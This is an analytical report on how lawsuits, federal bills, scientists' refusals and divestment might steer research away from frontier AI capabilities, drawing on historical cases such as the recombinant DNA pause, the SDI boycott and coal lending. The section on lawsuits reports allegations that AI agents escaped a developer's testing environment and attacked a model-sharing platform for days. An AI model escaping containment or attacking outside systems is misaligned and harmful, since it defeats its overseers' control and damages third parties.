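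DuPont could not redesign the implants and lost almost nothing by leaving the market, whereas the scanner manufacturers controlled the design of their product and earned most of their money from selling it. Liability is most likely to redirect research when the company that has to pay can make the product safer and wants to keep selling it.

Limiting liability can also reduce innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found fewer patents on medical devices after American states limited the damages patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. The decline was greatest in fields where patients sue most often, perhaps because doctors there had been the most eager to buy devices that prevent mistakes.

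### Lawsuits against AI companies

Like the scanner manufacturers, AI developers design their own systems and would lose a lot by leaving the market. It is less certain that they know how to make their systems safe enough.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents, programs that act on their own, got out of OpenAI's testing environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. The state also alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during testing, misled the public about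 its precautions and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

The suit would make it more expensive to test powerful models in an insecure environment. That favours some safety research, especially work on containing and monitoring AI agents, but not any alternative to capabilities research. The California Attorney General accepts that AI could bring great benefits if companies develop it safely. A company could respond by hiring more security staff and still develop the same models.

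A company could also respond by disclosing less. California is suing partly over OpenAI's statements about its safeguards and is using OpenAI's own count of incidents against it. Other developers may decide to promise less and keep fewer records. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce that risk, because companies would also be penalized for failing to report.

#### The suit to stop new models

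Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, filed a much broader case in the same San Francisco court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models. The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computers. They also claim they had to divert money from other work to deal with the threat.

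Nonprofits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta over practices they call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). They also want to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable ones (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

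This suit directly targets capabilities research. If it succeeded, the five companies could presumably still sell their existing models and study how to make them safer, so safety research would become relatively more attractive. But a judge would have to decide when a more reliable model counts as a more capable one. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, so researchers could join a competitor or move abroad. A California court cannot restrict trade with countries that allow the research, the way members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined.

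#### Suits over harm to users

Other cases concern products already on sale. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state claims that the company released and aggressively marketed its chatbot, ChatGPT, while concealing serious risks, according to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The state's legal theories include negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, among other remedies, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

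The size of such a penalty depends on what counts as a violation. A hundred misleading statements would cost $1 million at most, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of a million users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $10 billion.

Families have also brought cases. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. It is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed to this change, since politicians and newspapers were also paying attention.

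Suits of this kind make it more expensive to release a chatbot without protecting vulnerable users. This gives companies a reason to invest in better filters, age checks and research on how a model should respond to someone in distress. The suits have little effect on the models that most worry opponents of advanced AI, because a company can train a powerful system and use it only internally.

### The three federal bills

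American lawmakers had proposed three major bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. None had become law, but Democrats had just won control of Congress and were promising to regulate the industry. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. States could still pass stricter laws.

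| Bill | Main difference | Conduct it would make costlier | Alternative it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Developing advanced models without outside evaluation | Evaluation and risk assessment |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before release | Releasing a model that might fail review | Safety work that helps a model win approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and developer liability | Releasing or using unsafe models, and possibly increasing capabilities too fast | Research on control, reliability and human oversight |

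The FRONTIER Act would probably change research least. The original version, introduced in July, required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These duties create work for evaluators, but a company that complies can keep making its models more capable.

The MONITOR Act would give companies a stronger reason to pay for safety research, because a model that failed review would earn nothing from public sales. But if a model can pass the tests without being safer in practice, companies will spend some of that money on passing. A release licence also does little about models that a company uses only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would cover these too, since government evaluators would test models before internal use.

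The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Liability would give companies a reason to make agents more controllable, the kind of redirection that Galasso and Luo observed with scanners. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one, so the largest risks need some other kind of rule.

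The bill's most unusual provision comes closest to the Montreal Protocol's production limits. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or how much they put into developing frontier models. The center could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

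A limit on computing, like a shortage of it, gives companies a reason to get more out of each chip. A limit on the growth of capabilities removes much of that reason, because a more efficient method would only bring a company to the limit sooner. The company might instead use its researchers to make models cheaper or more reliable. However, regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities, and companies would have a reason to hide what their models can do.

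A limit imposed only by the United States could also favour foreign companies. It could send research abroad, as European restrictions did with GM crops. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, restricted CFCs across the rich world and penalised countries that did not join. The United States could try to close its market to models developed without similar limits, but foreign developers could still sell in other countries and use the models themselves.

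Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay might matter less for the direction of research. Patents on CFC substitutes were already rising in 1989, nine years before the first treaty's 50% cut was due, because companies believed the restrictions were coming. Companies had ended their earlier research programmes in 1981, when they stopped expecting restrictions.

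## Scientists' refusals and limits on research funding

Laws and lawsuits influence research from outside, mainly by changing what companies expect to earn. Scientists can also influence research themselves by agreeing that some work is wrong, dangerous or pointless. Such a norm can be powerful without any law because scientists control much of what other scientists need for a career.

Students tend to avoid fields their teachers consider disreputable. Departments hire people whose work their members respect. Peer reviewers, the scientists who judge papers for journals and applications for funders, can turn down research they consider unethical or hopeless. These decisions reinforce each other, since a researcher without grants publishes less, and one who publishes little has trouble finding a job or attracting students. Students' choices take longest to have an effect but may matter most.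 In Mehic's study of Swedish patents, the shift to green technology came from new inventors.

Scientists who refuse to do certain research commit only themselves, and others can take their place. When a funder restricts research, the limit applies to everyone who depends on its money, whether or not they agree, but it has little effect on people who can find money elsewhere.

### The recombinant DNA pause

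In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy this "recombinant DNA". Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The rules were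 voluntary until 1976, when the NIH made similar ones a condition of its grants.

The rules changed how scientists worked and occasionally where they worked. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England because the rules for human DNA were strict. A rival team working with the new company Genentech avoided most of the rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals, and it made human insulin first.

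Conditions for the pause were unusually good. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, the people asking for it were leaders in the field who would also have to stop, and everyone expected to resume soon. The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, after the feared accidents did not happen. The pause shows that scientists can halt their own work for some months, but the scientists who paused never meant to give up recombinant DNA for something else.

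### Refusing money for Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. For years it was mainly a research programme. When its officials began recruiting university scientists in the spring of 1985, they received about 3,000 inquiries.

Physics Today reported that two young researchers at Cornell University, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, started a campaign that May against taking the money. Scientists who signed their pledge promised not to seek or accept SDI funds. The campaign also began at the University of Illinois, and by October it had reached more than 40 campuses, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed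 by May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments.

The pledge was meant to influence Congress as much as research. In its text, published by the American Physical Society (APS), its signatories argued that the involvement of well-known universities would give the programme legitimacy when it needed political support. The Cornell physicist David Mermin similarly argued that Congress would take applications for funding as endorsements. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, treats it as a social movement that crossed the boundary between science and politics.

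SDI research continued, and Physics Today reported that the programme and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as the signatures accumulated. Simon Worden, an SDI official, replied to the critics that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed, and that very little of the research was basic science. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, SDI funding increased while support for energy and environmental research declined.

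Many people who worked in such laboratories could not realistically sign because they had little control over their funding sources, and for some a pledge would have meant promising to resign. Opponents in government and industrial laboratories wrote a letter to Congress instead. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in departments where a similar pledge circulated had signed by November 1986, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. But British organisations had already received £25.7 million in SDI contracts, nearly a third of it for government laboratories.

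Counting signatures also exaggerates how much research the programme lost, because it lost nothing when a physicist who had never wanted SDI money refused it. Some researchers who took the money had little interest in missiles. In *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Charles described a Cornell engineer who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

Some opponents of the weapons supported research on them. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen American physicists, 62% opposed deploying SDI systems and 23% supported it, but 77% favoured basic laboratory research on them. Jack Ruina, an engineer, urged caution about restraining research and putting pressure on colleagues, although he was deeply worried about the programme's goals (Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*). The Pentagon could also apply pressure. Donald Hicks, a senior official there, told the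 Senate that he did not much want department money to go to outspoken opponents of the department's aims.

Each year, Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for. The physicists probably contributed by making doubts about the technology respectable, though the federal deficit and arms control talks gave Congress other reasons. If so, the pledge affected the budget more by influencing Congress than by depriving the programme of researchers.

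### Limits on embryonic stem cell research

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. The method destroys an embryo, which many people consider wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing groups of these cells, known as cell lines, but not on new ones. He did not restrict private or state money. His decision led to the first federal grants for this research, though scientists had been hoping for fewer conditions. The National Institutes of Health had invited applications in 2000, under President Clinton, but had not awarded any money.

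The conditions were burdensome. Most of the approved lines had been in contact with mouse cells, which made them unsuitable for treating patients. Anyone who wanted to study newer lines had to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage, a brain researcher at the Salk Institute, as saying he was limiting his work in the field for this reason.

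Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) studied the policy's effect on research as a whole in *Growing Stem Cells*. They took 16 important articles on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and counted the later American and foreign articles that cited them. They did the same for 51 articles on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also emerged in the United States in 1998 but faced no restriction. Research was becoming more international in both fields. If American researchers lost more ground in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was a likely cause of the difference.

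In 2002–03, American follow-up research was about 59% below the level expected from this comparison. In 2004–07 it was 29% below, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Rich universities recovered best, with output from the top 25 returning almost to the expected level while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million in donations by 2006, and kept its embryonic work physically separate from federally funded research. Working with foreign scientists also helped. Articles they wrote with Americans declined in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments also promised money, but they made their first grants in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

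The estimates may be too high. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to the field, and if they did so partly because the United States had held back, the comparison overstates the American loss. The estimated shortfall of about 51% in American output for 2001 is also suspicious, because Bush announced the policy only in August of that year and research usually takes six months to a year to be published. Furman and colleagues attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but even that had little time to take effect.

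It is harder to tell whether scientists moved to the alternatives that opponents of embryo research preferred, such as stem cells from adults. Furman and colleagues avoided using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison because scientists could switch to it so easily. When they did make that comparison, American embryonic research fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. If many American scientists had moved from embryonic to other stem cells, the gap between the two fields should have been wider, so this result gives little sign of a large shift. However, the method follows only research that cites the chosen articles and would miss scientists who left for an entirely different field.

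### Reprogrammed adult cells

The most important alternative came from Japan. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned mouse skin cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. The next year Yamanaka's and Thomson's teams each did this with human cells.

Ethical concern was one of Yamanaka's motives. He has said that when he looked at a human embryo through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic, he thought of his daughters and wanted to find another way. He also had medical reasons, since a patient's immune system is less likely to reject cells made from the patient's own skin. American policy cannot have prompted his research, because he had begun planning it in Japan before Bush's decision.

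The alternative also depended on the research it was meant to replace. Yamanaka's team chose its candidate genes largely from those known to be important in embryonic stem cells, and needed embryonic cells to judge the quality of the reprogrammed ones. Donald found similar borrowing between dirty and clean technologies. A complete worldwide ban on embryonic stem cell research might therefore have delayed its replacement. Many laboratories adopted the new cells after 2007, but often used them alongside embryonic ones.

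### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Some biologists wanted to build one to learn how life works or to produce long-lasting medicines.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules could be catastrophic. Immune systems might fail to respond to it, because they recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack it. The group thought that nobody could build one for at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Some were giving up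 their own plans, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working toward a mirror cell until she studied the risks.

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium. Much of the disagreement was about the earlier steps toward making a mirror bacterium. Mirror proteins could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 scientists wanted research on them to continue. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins in cells, would help make these drugs but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror bacterium.

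So far, the warning has led scientists to drop a distant goal, but most of the research continues. This was relatively easy to accept because no company was selling a product that needed mirror bacteria, and chemists can make small mirror proteins without them. The norm will be harder to maintain if the remaining steps become cheap enough for a small laboratory that disagrees with it.

### The perceptrons controversy

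AI research has been redirected before. Neural networks, the basis of today's most capable systems, lost most of their support in the 1960s. Critics objected that they would not work, not that they were dangerous.

A neural network consists of many simple units and learns by adjusting the strength, or weight, of the connections between them. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced a version called the perceptron in the late 1950s. In a perceptron that processes images, each unit in a middle layer receives signals from some of the points in the image. An output unit adds up the weighted signals from the middle layer and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The rival approach, symbolic AI, represented knowledge as symbols and manipulated them using rules that programmers wrote. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) preferred symbolic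 AI, and in 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's machines could not do.

#### What Minsky and Papert proved

A small example shows the kind of limit they studied. Suppose an output unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. The unit should fire when exactly one input is on.

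| Inputs that are on | Should the unit fire? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 ≤ θ |
| Only the first | Yes | w₁ > θ |
| Only the second | Yes | w₂ > θ |
| Both | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

The two middle rows imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ. This contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights will work.

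An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both weights are 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the extra unit sends a signal of −2 when both inputs are on. The output fires when one input is on, because the total is 1, but not when both are on, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. To tell whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one middle unit connected to every point. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, it needs a unit connected to a number of points that grows with the size of the image, reaching many hundreds for an image of 100 by 100. Perceptrons were supposed to work by combining many simple local observations, which was not enough for these tasks, although an ordinary computer program could do both easily.

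Minsky and Papert's proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights, about which they offered only a pessimistic intuition. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that the simple perceptron had only ever been a first stage. He also pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. But researchers had no good method for training several layers, so Block could only promise progress.

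#### How the money moved

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a study by the sociologist Olazaran (1991) based on interviews and documents, found that most of the money had gone elsewhere before the publication of the book usually said to have ended research on neural networks. From 1964, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75% of American funding for AI for ten years. It preferred to fund a few large centres, and the main ones, including MIT, worked on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt relied on the Office of Naval Research, where grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could pay hundreds of thousands or millions.

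Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Research budgets grew more slowly from about 1965, and the military increasingly wanted practical results. Two other important groups gave up neural networks before the book came out. One of them, at the Stanford Research Institute, moved directly to the rival approach, symbolic AI, and used it to control a robot it built called Shakey.

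Minsky and Papert had begun their study in the early 1960s, partly to influence this competition. Papert later admitted that they were driven partly by a belief that neural networks were wasting funding and effort. An influential 1963 collection of AI papers reinforced the shift by leaving out neural networks, because its editors saw barely any progress in them.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that people came to see the proofs as a refutation of the whole approach because symbolic AI had become established and this view helped to justify symbolic AI. Papert was also sceptical of the standard history, which he compared to a fairy tale in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert).

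#### Why neural networks returned

A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg, continued to work on neural networks through the 1970s. In the 1980s, a method called backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Several people had discovered versions of it earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Computers had also become much cheaper, and symbolic programs had disappointed some of their supporters. According to Olazaran, researchers rewrote the official history of the dispute as neural networks revived.

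Scientific opinion and concentrated funding kept most AI researchers away from neural networks for almost 20 years. Their influence depended on a shared belief that neural networks would fail and on a rival approach that seemed to be succeeding. Opponents of capabilities research have neither advantage, and they have to persuade people to leave a field whose methods clearly work.

### What norms can do inside companies

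Companies now do most frontier AI research, and several of the usual ways of enforcing a norm work poorly on them. They don't need government grants, can keep their results secret and can ignore peer reviewers. They still have to hire people, so they depend on what students and experienced researchers are willing to do.

Employees of AI companies are in much the same position as the laboratory staff who could not sign the SDI pledge. A professor who turned down SDI money could usually stay at the university and study something else, but an employee who works on AI capabilities research may have to resign to refuse.

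Public appeals to companies have had little direct success. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted 143 people, most of them early signatories, and received 37 contributions. Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and one thought the letter gave companies cover to be cautious. The sample was small and included only people who chose to reply, but it suggests that many saw the letter as a public warning rather than a commitment. Most signatories were asking a few companies to stop, whereas Berg and his colleagues had promised to stop their own experiments.

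#### Resigning or staying

Resignation is a stronger commitment because the researcher gives up a job. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to the risk had surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

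On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning with his own programme of safety research, extended the call to safety-minded employees at frontier AI companies generally, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Employees who leave a company could slow it down if few others have their skills. Their departure could also make recruitment harder and show politicians that informed people are seriously worried. Employees who stay may lend the company credibility, as supporters of the SDI pledge feared universities would do for missile defence. Some safety research also makes products more reliable and therefore easier to sell, which can help pay for more capabilities research.

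The argument for staying depends on who would replace them. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 30 of whom are very worried about safety. If 20 of the 30 leave and only 10% of their replacements share their concern, the number of worried researchers falls from 30 to 12:

30 − 20 + 2 = 12

The company still has 100 researchers, but fewer of them would object to a dangerous plan. Employees can also study unreleased models, try to influence the company's decisions and warn outsiders if something goes wrong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed even though he puts the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He considers current models low-risk.

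The example assumes that the company can easily fill the vacancies. If it could replace only 5 of the 20 with people of similar ability, its research would probably slow. Staying also does little good if managers ignore the people who object. Whether it is better to leave or stay therefore depends on how rare someone's skills are and how much influence that person has, so the same advice is unlikely to suit a junior engineer and the head of a safety team.

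#### Where departing researchers go

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of where researchers go after leaving AI companies over safety, but the well-known cases vary. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main competitors, so their departure helped create another company doing capabilities research. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 to continue that work. Others left the leading AI companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a nonprofit research group and later joined the American government's AI safety institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and turned to forecasting.

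Broader figures suggest that many people simply change employers. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its 2025 talent report that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The figure covers all engineers who moved, whatever their reasons, so it is weak evidence about people who resign on principle. But it suggests that concern about one company can benefit a rival with a better reputation for safety without reducing capabilities research.

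Discouraging students from joining AI companies might eventually have more effect than persuading employees to resign, because the companies need a steady supply of new researchers, and graduates have not yet built careers there. But graduates would need somewhere else to use their skills, and the effect would take years. It would also weaken as AI systems took over more of the research, since companies would need fewer people.

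## Whether investors can redirect a technology by withdrawing money

Investors can try to take money away from a company, much as researchers who resign take away their skills. Investors who object to a company's research can sell their shares, as divestment campaigns ask them to do, or keep the shares and use the votes that come with them.

Selling a share takes no money out of the company. If a university sells $10 million of shares to a pension fund, the pension fund pays the university, and the company's cash doesn't change. The sale can hurt the company only by lowering its share price. If the company wants to raise $10 billion for a data centre, it has to issue 100 million new shares at $100 each, but 125 million at $80, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the business. The return that investors demand is the company's cost of capital, and when it rises, fewer projects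 are worth paying for.

Shareholders can vote at meetings, propose resolutions and bargain with managers. Investors who sell their shares give up that influence, usually to buyers who care less about the issue. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, therefore advise investors who want to change a company to buy shares and vote. They also suggest financing useful projects that would otherwise go unfunded because ordinary investors would reject them as unprofitable.

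### How much selling raises the cost of capital

In slides on the same research, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give a formula for how much divestment adds to the cost of capital of the shunned companies, compared with other companies:

Increase ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1−γ) × (1−ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that stocks have historically earned over safe assets, about 6% a year. V is the shunned companies' fraction of the stock market's value, and γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to own them. The correlation ρ measures how closely the shunned stocks move with the rest of the market, where 1 means they move perfectly together.

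For American shares that a well-known ethical index leaves out, V is 27% and ρ is 0.93. About 2% of the money in mutual funds is in ethical funds. The increase is then

0.06 × 0.27 × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045

or 0.0045 of a percentage point.

| Share of wealth that divests | Increase in cost of capital (percentage points) | Extra yearly return needed on a $1 billion project |
|---|---|---|
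| 2% | 0.0045 | $45,000 |
| One third | 0.11 | $1.1 million |
| Half | 0.22 | $2.2 million |
| 80% | 0.88 | $8.8 million |

The effect is small because other investors buy the shares. When investors with 2% of wealth sell, those with the other 98% have to hold slightly more of the shunned companies. They want a discount for being less diversified, but the discount is tiny because the shunned shares move closely with the rest of the market. The correlation is 0.93, so only about 14% of the variation in the shunned shares is independent of the rest of the market, and owning more of them adds little risk. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that more than 80% of the market would have to divest to affect companies' decisions much.

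They also checked how share prices changed between 2002 and 2021 when companies joined or left the ethical index, which the largest ethical index fund follows. The share prices of companies that joined rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

The formula assumes that any investor can easily buy any share. This assumption is reasonable for large American companies but poor for a mining company that borrows from the same two banks every year.

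### South Africa

The campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial rule, is the usual model for later divestment campaigns. American activists asked universities and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business there. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had done so, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked for the South Africa boycott's effect on prices, partly by using an event study. This method compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's overall movement. They chose 10 political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). They found little discernible effect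 on American companies and banks with South African operations, or on South African markets. Most of the companies did so little business in the country that leaving it hardly changed their value. Teoh and colleagues also thought that the boycott had mainly moved shares and operations to investors and countries that cared less about apartheid.

Share prices measure only part of a political campaign's effect. The divestment movement kept apartheid in the news, and in 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Lenders did more visible damage than shareholders. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, other banks followed, and the government had to suspend repayments. The banks were under pressure from activists, but they also feared losing their money because of unrest.

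### Fossil fuel companies

Campaigns against fossil fuels have had a clearer effect on share prices. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* covers 51 fossil fuel companies on American stock exchanges and 116 announcements made between 2014 and 2019. The companies' share prices fell around the announcements, and the size of the divesting investor partly explained the falls.

This does not necessarily contradict the formula. Traders may have taken the announcements as a sign that governments would soon regulate the industry, which would lower the value of the shares no matter who owned them. Supporters of divestment often argue that pledges make an industry disreputable and so make regulation more likely. In 2018 the oil company Shell named the campaign in its annual report as a risk to its share price and its access to capital, according to S&P Global.

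Newly raised money is a better measure than share prices because companies can spend it. Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2021), in *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, tracked bank loans, bonds and share issues in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. In countries where investors made more divestment pledges, domestic oil and gas companies raised less money, especially if environmental policy was strict. But strict policy may also have discouraged lenders directly, and countries with many pledges probably differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

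Ascui told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that worldwide oil and gas finance had grown by more than 8% a year since the divestment movement began in 2008, even though institutions with $14 trillion in assets had pledged to divest. The $14 trillion figure overstates the pressure on oil companies because it includes everything the institutions own, not only the fossil fuel shares they sold.

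### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The best evidence that withdrawing money can work comes from coal. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, identified 82 banks that had published policies on coal by 2021 and scored each policy from 0 to 1 by how many kinds of lending it ruled out. The Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out little except lending for new coal power stations and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays scored 0.93. It refused to finance new coal mines and power stations, and planned to drop companies that earned more than a set share of their revenue from coal, with the limit falling from 50% in 2020 to 10% in 2030.

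They then calculated how exposed each coal company was, using the banks it had relied on from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed. If a company had raised 60% of its debt through a bank that later scored 0.93 and 40% through one that later scored 0.14, its exposure would be

0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.14 ≈ 0.61

This method reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect, because a company could not have chosen its banks in 2010 based on coal policies that did not yet exist. Green and Vallee also compared companies of similar size in the same country, so a national fall in demand for coal would not by itself explain the result.

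A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a company's yearly borrowing by about 20%. Small companies and those that depended heavily on coal lost the most. Green and Vallee found no sign that companies replaced the money by borrowing from new banks or issuing shares, though existing lenders without a policy may have lent somewhat more. After 2015, coal power stations whose owners were one standard deviation more exposed were 41% more likely to close in any given year.

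The working paper version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated the resulting cut in emissions at about one gigaton of carbon dioxide by 2022. This was an upper bound, because other power stations had to replace some of the electricity. The published version lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatons.

Other attempts to cut off credit have failed. *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, a study of earlier policies against mountaintop mining, found no meaningful change in average lending or mining, although large banks and banks under media pressure did cut back. Some banks apparently announced a policy to improve their image and kept lending. Green and Vallee discuss Operation Choke Point, in which the American Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain kinds of business. The borrowers found other lenders because too few banks had stopped lending to them. By contrast, the banks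 that adopted coal policies had supplied about 60% of the coal industry's debt.

#### Why loans are easier to cut off than shares

A small mining company may struggle to replace a bank that stops lending to it. The old bank spent years learning about the company's mines and managers, and a new bank would have to learn all this before it could lend. It might also wonder why the old one had left. Large companies depend less on any single bank because they publish detailed accounts and can sell bonds to thousands of investors. Their shareholders are even easier to replace, since other investors can buy their shares within seconds.

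A refusal to lend also hurts a company more than a slightly higher cost of capital, because a company that pays an extra 0.1% can still build its mine, while one that can't borrow has to wait or give up. Green and Vallee found that most of the fall in borrowing came from companies that raised no debt at all in a year, rather than from companies that took smaller loans.

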